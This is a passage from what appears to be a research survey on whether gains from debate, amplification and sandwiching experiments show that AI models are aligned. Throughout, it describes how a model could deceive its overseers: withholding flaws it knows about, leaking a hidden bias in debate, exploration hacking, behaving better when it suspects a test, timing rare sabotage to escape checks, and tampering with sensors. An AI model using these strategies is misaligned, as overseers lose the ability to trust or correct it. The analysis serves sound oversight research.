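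A gap doesn't show that a model is hiding anything, because the model may be unable to explain what it recognizes. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain what makes a particular photograph a cat. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws, and correctly predict a flaw without knowing what it is. A model that deliberately withheld flaws it knew about would produce the same kind of gap, so the measurement can't distinguish these cases.

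Closing the gap wouldn't rule out concealment either, because the measure of recognition relies on the model's own estimate of how likely a flaw is. A model that concealed a flaw in both this estimate and its critique would show no gap.

Saunders and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick out the honest summary from a pair written by the same person, one honest and one misleading. In one method, the model directly estimated whether a summary had a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques, selected the one people would probably find most helpful, and counted a strong critique as evidence against the summary. The second method amounts to a two-step debate in which a model predicts the human verdict.

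Writing more critiques improved the second method, but it never matched the direct estimate and seemed to level off below it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a simple two-step debate would probably work worse on this task than training on people's direct judgments. This is only weak evidence against debate in general, because people can judge these summaries reasonably well without a debate, and the model that rated the critiques may have scored valid but trivial complaints above serious ones.

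### Arguments about short stories

Two studies from 2022 tested debate with people in every role, partly to collect examples from which language models could later learn to argue. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question came with the right answer and a wrong one that earlier readers had found tempting.

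Fourteen professional writers read the passages. For each question, they wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for each answer, supported by one to three quotes. They earned 10 cents for every judge who chose a right answer they had argued for, and 50 cents for every judge who chose a wrong one. The writers therefore knew the story and had a financial reason to make the wrong answers convincing.

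The judges were 194 online workers who had only 90 seconds with each passage. Some saw just the passage, some also saw quotes for both answers, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. The group that saw quotes without arguments was a useful baseline, because any benefit of debate might come from pointing judges to the right part of the text.

About half of the wrong answers had both fooled most hurried readers and struck careful readers as the most tempting alternative. On these questions, judges who saw only the passage were right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy was 73.3% when they also saw quotes, and 71.7% when they saw both quotes and arguments. Judges were more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey afterward said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored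 them, although this made no clear difference to their accuracy.

The writers didn't respond to each other, so nobody had a chance to refute a false argument. A judge might find both arguments convincing and have no way to decide between them. The study therefore couldn't test the main reason for expecting debate to favor the truth.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was a follow-up study that added rebuttals. The researchers hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments, again with a larger bonus for persuading judges of the wrong answer. They chose the best 16 of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. The payments made answering worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure in one part of the study and at least 75% sure in the other.

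| What the judges saw | Payment favored answering at | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and quotes | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passage, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Passage and quotes | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passage, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either payment scheme. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and those for the right answer scored higher.

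This is a narrow negative result for the competitiveness claim. On questions like these, a debate didn't help an overseer judge answers any better than a few well-chosen quotes, which take less work to produce. With only 16 judges, though, the follow-up study could have missed a small effect in either direction. Averaging can also hide effects if arguments help people on some questions and mislead them on others.

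The studies are weak evidence about longer debates or harder subjects. Each argument received at most one rebuttal. The judges couldn't ask questions, but they could search the passage for the answer themselves. Debate should help most when the debaters know something that the judge can't look up in a few minutes. Parrish and colleagues limited their conclusion to reading comprehension and left open whether debate would help with highly technical questions.

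Despite this null result, a debater who wanted to win would usually have done better by defending the truth. With arguments and rebuttals, and payment that favored answering at 60%, judges chose the right answer about 3.5 times as often as the wrong one. Without any arguments, the ratio was 4.3 to one. Truth had the advantage because judges could find evidence for it in the passage, and debate didn't measurably strengthen that advantage. These results give no reason to expect honesty to win on a question where the judge can't find such evidence.

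Both studies also required somebody to defend the wrong answer to every question, though Irving and colleagues' rules for debate don't call for this. If training made false answers rare, judges would seldom face the situation that Parrish and colleagues tested. But training is less likely to make false answers rare if judges handle them badly. Judges' responses to assigned lies are therefore relevant to the alignment claim, but we can't infer from them how often trained debaters would choose to lie.

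### Judge accuracy in 2026

Later debates between stronger models have helped human judges on some tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments included 507 people. In the experiment where individual judges read a debate about the question they had to answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The model defended the false side because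 it was instructed to, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average arguments, not the most misleading ones a debater could find.

Researchers have since also trained debaters to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that this training made judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that it made a model less likely to exploit a weaker AI judge's mistakes in mathematics, provided that the researchers limited the length of the critic's replies. Debaters can exploit human judges' weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied 369 people judging debates about detective stories and found that deliberately manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts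 by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

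## Why a gain in performance says little about intent

Suppose a model scores higher on hard questions with decomposition or debate than without. The strength of this gain as evidence that the scheme also preserves intent depends on how likely the same gain would have been if the scheme didn't preserve intent. The argument for treating it as evidence is that the model used its extra ability to give the overseer better answers.

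### A gain that was likely either way

The following numbers are only illustrative. Before the experiment, there is a 50% chance that the scheme preserves intent. If it does, there is an 80% chance of a gain in performance. If it doesn't, the chance is 75%.

Out of 200 such schemes, 100 would preserve intent, and 80 of those would show a gain. Of the other 100, 75 would show one too. So 80 of the 155 schemes with a gain preserve intent, which is about 52%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

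P(intent preserved | gain) = (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.50) ≈ 0.52

The gain moves the estimate by less than two percentage points because a gain is about as likely whether or not the scheme preserves intent. The size of the change depends on the ratio between those two chances. If a scheme that fails to preserve intent had only a 20% chance of a gain, the same result would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

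In many experiments, a model with other aims is probably about as likely to score well as an aligned one, because it often has no reason to fail the test. Hubinger gives the example of an agent whose training environment rewards following human instructions. The agent might come to accept human control, or it might follow instructions only because it believes this will help it acquire more resources. In either case it follows the instructions and scores well.

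Ten independent gains with the same two chances would raise the estimate to about 66%, but repeating the experiment ten times would raise it by less, because the results wouldn't be independent. A model that answers one test correctly to build up a good record will answer the other nine correctly for the same reason.

A gain can even count against the alignment claim. If the score is a judge's approval rather than a match with an answer key, a model that optimizes only for approval may be more likely to improve than one that keeps the intended goal. If a gain has a 75% chance when the scheme preserves intent and an 80% chance when it doesn't, observing one lowers the probability that the scheme preserves intent from 50% to about 48%.

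Holland and colleagues show mathematically how a debater can serve another aim without losing debates. In their model, a debater estimates the probability of each step in a long computation, and the judge rejects an estimate only if it is off by more than a fixed tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points and the right estimate is 60%. The debater can report 61% or 59%, depending on a fact unrelated to the question, and still win. Each estimate reveals very little about that fact, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A bias twice as large reveals about four times as much, though a large enough bias makes the debater start to lose debates.

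As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for a persistent bias across several rounds, though this gives the judge more work. Their result shows that a debater can introduce such a bias even when the verdicts are correct, but it doesn't show that trained debaters would do so.

### What the tests leave out

A benchmark score is an average, while the alignment claim also covers the worst cases. Suppose a model deliberately misleads its overseer in one answer out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer, and a single one would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. The test would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one. These figures assume that the misleading answers occur at random. A model that misleads only when it can do real damage might never do so in a test of any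 size.

Experimenters can get closer to the worst case by searching for failures. For example, a separate team could look for inputs on which the model misleads its overseer, and report the worst behavior it finds with a given amount of effort. The liar in the MNIST debates similarly tried thousands of continuations to find pixels that would fool the judge.

A developer can also limit the model to tasks where good average behavior is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes alignment. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad actions can't cause great harm by themselves. One deliberate error in 10,000 may be tolerable in a model that sorts customer complaints, but not in one that can delete a hospital's records.

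A task can be graded only if somebody can check the result, but the alignment claim matters most where the overseer can't. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that this is why systems smarter than people are hard to oversee. The overseer has to hope that good behavior on checkable tasks carries over to the others. It should if the model behaved well because it was trying to help, but it may not if the model expected to be checked and behaved well for that reason.

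Experimenters can partly close this gap by having different people supervise and grade the model. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts then grade its answers. The non-experts can't check the answers on their own, but the experimenter still finds out whether they were right. This works only for questions that some expert can answer, and the result may not carry over if the model can tell that an expert will grade it.

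Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the model did so in 96% of runs, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

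*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small trial that measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in a single environment. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version of the model, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the trial very tentative.

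Another gap is that most of the experiments with GPT-3-era models relied on prompting. Training makes successful tricks more common, but a prompted debater that fools the judge is no more likely to use the same trick in the next debate, because prompting doesn't train it.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers flatter the judge, who approves 75% of those answers but only 60% of the rest. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of answer by their approval rates, flattering answers will make up about 64% of the total after 20 rounds. In an experiment that only prompts the model, flattering answers would stay at 2% and hardly affect the score.

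According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that training on people's ratings gives models an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach them to really help.

To test for this pressure, an experimenter can train a model on the judge's verdicts and track how often the judge approves the model's answers and how often those answers are right, according to an answer key not used in training. If approval climbs from 70% to 90% while accuracy stays at 65%, the model is learning to win the judge's approval without becoming more accurate. The later studies that trained debaters to win come closer to this design than the prompted experiments do. Even this test would miss a model that serves another aim while giving correct answers, like the debater in Holland and colleagues' model.

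An experiment with only one round of amplification also can't show what happens when each model helps to train the next. Suppose a bias toward expensive options affects 5% of the first model's recommendations. If each round increases that share by a fifth, it will be 6% after one round and 31% after ten. If each round reduces it by a fifth, it will be 4% after one round and about 0.5% after ten. In a test of 200 questions, the two cases would produce 12 and 8 biased recommendations after one round, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten rounds, they would produce about 62 and one.

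Researchers could therefore give the first model a small, known bias and follow it through many rounds. This would also test Christiano's argument that corrigible systems correct small errors instead of letting them accumulate. The 2018 puzzle experiment repeated the full loop, but it involved no human preferences that a model could misrepresent. In debate, the counterpart to repeated rounds is depth, the number of times the debaters split a claim into smaller ones. Buhl and colleagues note that most earlier debate experiments used simple rules with little depth.

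Hubinger describes a form of amplification with checks between rounds. Before a new model becomes the next assistant, a person assisted by the current model inspects it for deception or other dangerous behavior. The person can examine the new model's internal workings and try to provoke bad behavior. The checks have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model might start to hide it.

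If Hubinger (2025) is right that training a model purely to predict text produces "a predictor, not an agent", GPT-3 probably wasn't pursuing aims of its own. Testing whether a scheme can restrain a model that does have such aims would then require a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden aim.

### Performance as a necessary condition

The best reply to these objections is that good performance is necessary even if it isn't sufficient. Hubinger considers outer alignment, inner alignment and both kinds of competitiveness necessary in any account of how to build safe advanced AI with current machine learning. Experiments on performance are therefore worth running even if they show almost nothing about intent, because they can rule out a scheme or remove one reason to reject it.

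Suppose there is a 50% chance that a scheme is competitive and, independently, a 50% chance that it preserves intent. The chance that it does both is 25%. That chance falls to zero if experiments refute the competitiveness claim, and rises to 50% if they confirm it beyond doubt. Further gains in performance can't raise it above 50%, because none of these results changes the chance that the scheme preserves intent.

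A gain in performance is more relevant to alignment when the score measures something that both the competitiveness claim and the alignment claim depend on. In debate, the judge's verdict is also the training signal. If judges usually choose the wrong side on some type of question, training on their verdicts will reward false answers to it. Better judging removes this danger for the questions tested, so judge accuracy matters for alignment as well as performance. In the GPT-3 arithmetic tests, by contrast, a program checked the answers, and a low score would only have meant that decomposition didn't help.

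Failures can also be less informative than the reply suggests. A failure is strong evidence against a scheme only if a good scheme would probably have passed under the same conditions. Suppose a good scheme has a 95% chance of passing a test and a bad one has a 20% chance. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the chance that the scheme is good to about 6%. But if the model is so weak that even a good scheme has only a 30% chance of passing, a failure lowers it only to about 47%. Many of the early failures happened under similarly poor conditions. Players in the relay had ten minutes each, and GPT-3 often produced unbalanced brackets.

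The value of a success depends on how many other ways of failing remain. For debate, Buhl and colleagues describe in detail what else would have to be true.

### From success in debate to honesty in use

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. They focus on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

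The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. In about 12 hours, it does what would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. They train the agent with a form of debate such as the prover-estimator protocol, and keep training it while it is in use. The argument that the agent is safe has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing strategy.
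2. Debaters near such an equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays below a chosen limit while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

An experiment in which debate makes judges more accurate supports only part of the second step. The table lists the main assumptions behind the whole argument. Buhl and colleagues don't themselves sort these assumptions by competitiveness and alignment, and some could go under either heading.

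| Assumption | Step | What happens if it is false | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters don't avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | 1 | Training stalls while the debaters hold something back | Alignment |
| Human judges, and the model that imitates them, make few systematic errors | 2 | Training rewards answers that exploit the errors | Alignment |
| Convincing step-by-step arguments don't lead to false answers | 2 | A debater can win by, for example, changing what a word means between steps | Alignment |
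| Continued training keeps up with new situations | 3 | The agent gives more wrong answers in use than in training | Alignment |
| A few bad actions can't do great harm | 4 | A low error rate isn't enough for safety | Alignment |
| Training can find near-equilibrium strategies in a realistic time | 1 | The debaters play badly, and their answers are unreliable | Both |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | 2 | False answers get through, or judges have to reject long true arguments | Both |
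| True answers have convincing step-by-step arguments | 2 | The agent can't defend good judgments that rest on experience | Competitiveness |
| Small changes in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the conclusion | 2 | The protocol gives no answer | Competitiveness |

A high score is especially weak evidence that a debater isn't holding back. Suppose a debater could make a strong counterargument but withholds it to keep people from learning about it. If the debater never uses the counterargument, training can't reinforce its use. The debater's score eventually levels off, just as it would if there were nothing left to learn. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and consider the lack of a reliable way to rule it out a major gap in their case. One test they suggest is to stop training one debater and continue training its opponent. If the first debater's rewards don't fall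 much, this is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest assumptions to secure. Researchers could compare people's judgments with known answers in a field such as mathematics, though they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. In 2025 they noted that debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but that this gain had not yet extended to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

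In the safety case, Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and don't infer good intent from those answers. They treat every remaining error as if it led to the worst possible outcome, then argue that the agent can't make enough errors to do serious harm.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of sabotage is about one in nine million per run. But an agent that wanted to sabotage the research wouldn't act badly at random. It could take 100 bad actions in one run and none in the next 99, and still average 0.1%.

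Continued training is meant to stop such a run, because the developers use debates to evaluate every action and regularly retrain the agent on the results. This works only if the debates expose the bad actions. Buhl and colleagues' main concern in the fourth step is an agent that saves its harmful actions for cases where the judges won't catch them.

The developers also check the final paper in several debates and use it only if it passes all of them. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent debates, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if it passes the first debate because of a bias that all the judges share, it will probably pass the other four too. Extra checks also make the system less useful, because a sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate has only a 77% chance of passing all five.

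Buhl and colleagues also give a formula for how far the agent's results could fall short of an aligned system's. The total shortfall grows no faster than some multiple of

ρk√T + ρεT

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T is the total number of decisions, and ε is the share of answers that are still wrong after training. If the agent makes 100 times as many decisions, the first term becomes ten times as large and the second becomes 100 times as large, so the average loss per decision approaches a level determined by ε. This is acceptable if ρ is small, but the formula gives little assurance of safety if a single decision can cause a catastrophe.

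*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on alignment often uses safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch, which covers both the agent's training and its use. But the sketch depends on techniques that don't exist yet, and Buhl and colleagues call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

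In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth steps no longer work, and the developers would need other evidence that the agent won't behave differently when an error would be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a theorem limiting the agent's errors should still make people take seriously the possibility that it is fully aligned. This also infers intent from performance, but a proven limit on errors and a guarantee that the debaters aren't holding back are much stronger evidence than a higher benchmark score. Buhl and colleagues leave open how far honest answers to questions would translate into aligned actions.

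## When a gain in performance is evidence of alignment

The distinction between performance and intent is weakest for a model that has the knowledge to help its user but doesn't do so. Getting such a model to apply its knowledge to what the user wants raises its score, and also seems to make it more aligned, because its only fault was failing to do this. If this is right, a better score for such a model measures a gain in alignment, and it is a mistake to separate the competitiveness claim sharply from the alignment claim.

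### Medical advice from GPT-3

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) makes this argument using the example of health advice. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could probably give better advice than the people who answer questions on Reddit or Facebook. But it was trained only to continue text.

Suppose a user asks GPT-3, "I've had a sore throat and a fever for three days. What should I do?" On the internet, strangers with no medical training often answer such questions, so GPT-3 might write a similar answer and recommend garlic. Cotra calls this "a strange improv game" in which the model pretends to be a random internet user. If the user instead presents the question as part of a consultation with a careful doctor, the reply may be much better. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and the new prompt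 contains no medical facts, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind the better reply.

Cotra asks how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get the best medical advice it can give, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. To separate this from ordinary progress in capability, researchers have to use an existing model without making it larger. They should also choose a task that no simple program can score. AlphaGo Zero is a poor test case because the result of each game is enough to draw out all its skill at Go.

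The example shows that a higher score can mean that users get more of what a model knows, but it is weaker evidence of what the model is trying to do. A prompt about a careful doctor may lead GPT-3 to imitate one without making it try to help anyone. By Christiano's definition, a model is aligned only if it tries to do what the user wants. The difference hardly matters to someone asking about a sore throat, but it could matter a great deal with a more capable model that gave good advice temporarily, for its own reasons.

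### How sandwiching works

Cotra's proposed test is sandwiching, so called because the model's ability at a task lies between that of two groups of people. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, and software engineers would then judge the result. Similarly, people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates into French. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the full procedure:

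1. Researchers choose a task that the model could do better than the non-experts but not as well as the experts.
2. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may use any method, including help from the model, but nothing that the experts have said or written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model is doing well.
4. The experts grade the model and compare it with one that they supervised themselves.
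5. The researchers improve the method and start again.

The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can use it when no experts can check the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any person.

A model supervised directly by experts serves as a reference for how well the model can perform. Suppose a model answers 60% of medical questions correctly when asked directly, and 85% after doctors have trained it. If people with no medical knowledge get it to 80% by some other method, they have recovered 20 of the 25 percentage points that the doctors' training added. Without the doctor-trained model, nobody would know whether 80% was close to the model's best.

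Non-experts could succeed by splitting the task into parts, having models explain technical terms, or asking a model to justify its answers. Sandwiching is therefore a way to test amplification, critique or debate, not an alternative to them.

### People and a model answering together

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic. They say a model is capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs the task poorly when simply asked to do it. This definition makes the argument from latent knowledge part of the meaning of "misaligned" and doesn't refer to motives.

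The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, and many of them require specialized knowledge. QuALITY has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they couldn't read the whole story, and even capable readers could serve as the non-experts that the design needs.

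Five people worked on each question set. They first answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant, then answered another 100 alone, without web access. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored far higher alone than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, respectively). Including them would have undermined the premise that the model had knowledge the participants lacked, but excluding them makes it harder to see when the model fails to help.

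| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

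People working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best score alone and much higher than people working alone, but lower than the estimates for experts. The result is good evidence for amplification's assumption that a person and an unreliable model together can outperform either one alone.

Bowman and colleagues also take the improvement over the model's own scores as initial evidence that the model was somewhat misaligned in their sense. If people could get better answers out of it, it presumably had abilities that it didn't use when asked directly. But the scores could also be higher because people and the model get different questions wrong. On MMLU, each was wrong about 43% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only about 18% of the questions. A person who could always tell whether they or the model was right would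 then score about 82%, even if the model never gave a better answer than it did when asked directly. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 79%. The teams scored a little below both figures, so their scores alone don't show that anyone drew out unused abilities.

The conversations provide better evidence. Participants found that the model did better when they asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question and restarted the conversation each time. Asking for the steps of a calculation also helped. Bowman and colleagues report that such simple strategies seemed to get the model to argue for the right answer more often than it would have chosen it on its own.

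### What the experiment did not vary

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment relied on the model's statements, so a model that tried to mislead them could have lowered their scores. This makes the design more relevant to the alignment claim than most decomposition experiments, in which a program checks the answers and no overseer has to decide what to believe. But Bowman and colleagues used only one model, trained to be helpful, and did not compare it with one that tried to mislead. The experiment therefore measures how well people cope with an assistant's unintentional mistakes.

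Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. On MMLU, the model's help raised average confidence from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. Even at the highest possible confidence, the weighted vote of all four people was wrong about 19% of the time.

On QuALITY, participants could ask the model for a quote and look for it in the story. Their stated confidence matched their accuracy much better with the model than without it. On MMLU, the model made this match worse. The two tasks differ in other ways too, and each group had only four people, but the pattern suggests that the model's help is safer where the overseer can check it. The alignment claim is mainly about cases where the overseer can't.

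The experiment also kept the oversight method fixed. Participants talked to the model in ordinary chat. Bowman and colleagues call this a trivial baseline and name debate and amplification as techniques to test later. Nobody trained the model on the teams' answers, so there was no distillation. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But seeing the answers removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, deciding without an answer key whether a method has become reliable enough to use.

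### The exchange in 2021

Hubinger and Yudkowsky, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky was much more positive than Cotra had expected, while Hubinger at first thought other work would be more valuable.

Hubinger wanted researchers to study directly how to get a model to tell people everything it knows. Making GPT-3 useful for medicine would require a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and Hubinger expected this to take up most of the effort and teach little about alignment. For example, a team might raise its score by adding a good list of drug interactions, which would improve the model's advice without getting the model to share more of what it already knew.

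Cotra replied that alignment means getting a model to try to do what people want, and didn't see how anyone could separate it completely from a task. Hubinger agreed that alignment couldn't be separated from a task any more than capability could, and drew a comparison with research on Go. Researchers learn a lot about AI from a general method for learning Go, but very little from a program full of Go tricks. Both considered *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) a good example of the general kind of work. In that experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's judgments until its summaries of Reddit posts were better than those the posts' writers had supplied.

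Hubinger and Cotra still disagreed about how to describe the goal to other researchers. Hubinger suggested asking them to make GPT-3 honest. Cotra worried that this would lead to routine work on errors that people can easily notice, rather than on what she saw as the interesting problem, supervising a model that knows more than its overseers. Hubinger thought this was a good point.

Cotra gave several reasons not to follow a related suggestion, which was to present the work as a test of Christiano's agenda. Few people understood the agenda well enough to design good experiments on it or to judge whether an experiment had helped. It was also changing quickly and might look quite different within a year or two. Cotra wanted to attract researchers who didn't believe in any existing agenda, and thought that practical experience and better AI assistants would be valuable even if no proposed solution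 worked. Sandwiching results therefore count for or against iterated amplification only if the non-experts used something like it.

Yudkowsky liked the original problem, which was that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for research that looked inside the model than for research that applied pressure from outside. Sandwiching seemed to him a different and more ambitious project, because it tries to make a system perform better than its training data. He described this as asking for "a capability solution" and hoping the result would be easier to align.

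But Yudkowsky also thought sandwiching might test whether a method avoids fooling people. Researchers could develop a method with people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check the results. The model would have to be too weak to fool the second group, and the researchers couldn't try too many times. If each bad method has a 5% chance of getting past the second group by luck, and researchers try 20 of them, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

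John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the published version. Wentworth expected the project to be useless or even harmful if human feedback was the only measure of success. People can't reliably tell good results from results that merely look good, Wentworth argued, so training on their approval produces the latter. Such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their training rewards looking good to people.

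Wentworth considered sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal because it addresses this problem, provided the experts take no part in the training. But Wentworth gave an 80% chance that no method would solve it across many domains without major conceptual progress, citing as evidence that business owners have had similar trouble with lawyers for centuries. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law usually gets a better contract. Cotra thought researchers had not yet tried enough to know whether the problem was easy or very hard, and that trying to solve it might lead to the conceptual progress.

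### When a higher score does measure alignment

The argument from latent knowledge works if researchers know that the model already has the knowledge, if the grader is independent of the overseer, and if training hasn't rewarded the model for persuading people.

If a model lacks the knowledge a task requires, a better score means that something else supplied it. One reader of Cotra's post described two possibilities for GPT-3. It might represent the truth about medicine and then add the errors typical of the person it is imitating. Or it might contain many plausible statements but nothing that distinguishes good advice from nonsense, so someone else would have to supply the distinction. Only in the first case would better advice mean that the model was expressing more of the knowledge it already had. The reader suspected that GPT-3 was somewhere between the two.

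A model can also have the knowledge but be unable to apply it. GPT-3 did much better at EleutherAI's arithmetic problems when it wrote out the steps, but it hadn't necessarily been withholding the right answers before. It may have been unable to work them out without writing down intermediate results, in which case the improvement was a gain in capability. The gap that Saunders and colleagues measured between recognizing a flaw and stating it is closer to the evidence needed for a claim about alignment, because the model can demonstrably detect the flaw.

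The grader has to be independent because an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge may approve a wrong answer, so approval can rise without a gain in accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained a summarization model to raise the ratings that a second model predicted people would give. When they pushed this training too far, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive.

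Once a model is better than every expert, no group of people can act as the independent grader. Cotra suggests grading the model against later events instead. For example, researchers could train one stock-picking model on the judgments of people with AI assistance and another on which stocks had gone up after a year, then compare the two. This might work during research, but Cotra warns that a sufficiently capable system could eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes.

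A model rewarded for persuasion during training can still earn a high score from an independent grader, because it will answer correctly wherever the truth is the easiest answer to make convincing. The score then shows that the overseer is hard to fool on those questions, but the model may behave differently where a false answer is more convincing. If nothing in training rewarded persuasion, this explanation of a high score is less likely, and the score is better evidence that the model will also use its knowledge for the user elsewhere.

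This condition has become harder to meet since GPT-3, because developers now routinely train models on ratings and test results. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes recent models as seeking apparent success and reports that they seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. If these models could do better, getting them to try would be a real gain in alignment. But that gain would be hard to measure, because people can't easily tell good work from bad on these tasks.

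Bowman and colleagues' experiment partly meets the three conditions. The answer key was independent of the participants. The model probably had some of the knowledge, judging by the conversations and by its higher scores when it reasoned in writing. But it had been trained on human preferences, which can reward persuasion. One participant preferred true-or-false questions partly because they made the model less prone to "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me".

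Even a result that meets all three conditions covers only the tasks that somebody graded. Cotra concedes that the proposed projects aren't designed to catch a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Cotra hopes that milder forms of this behavior will appear first, in models too weak to do serious harm, and that researchers who have worked on such projects will recognize them.

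### Sandwiching and the induction step

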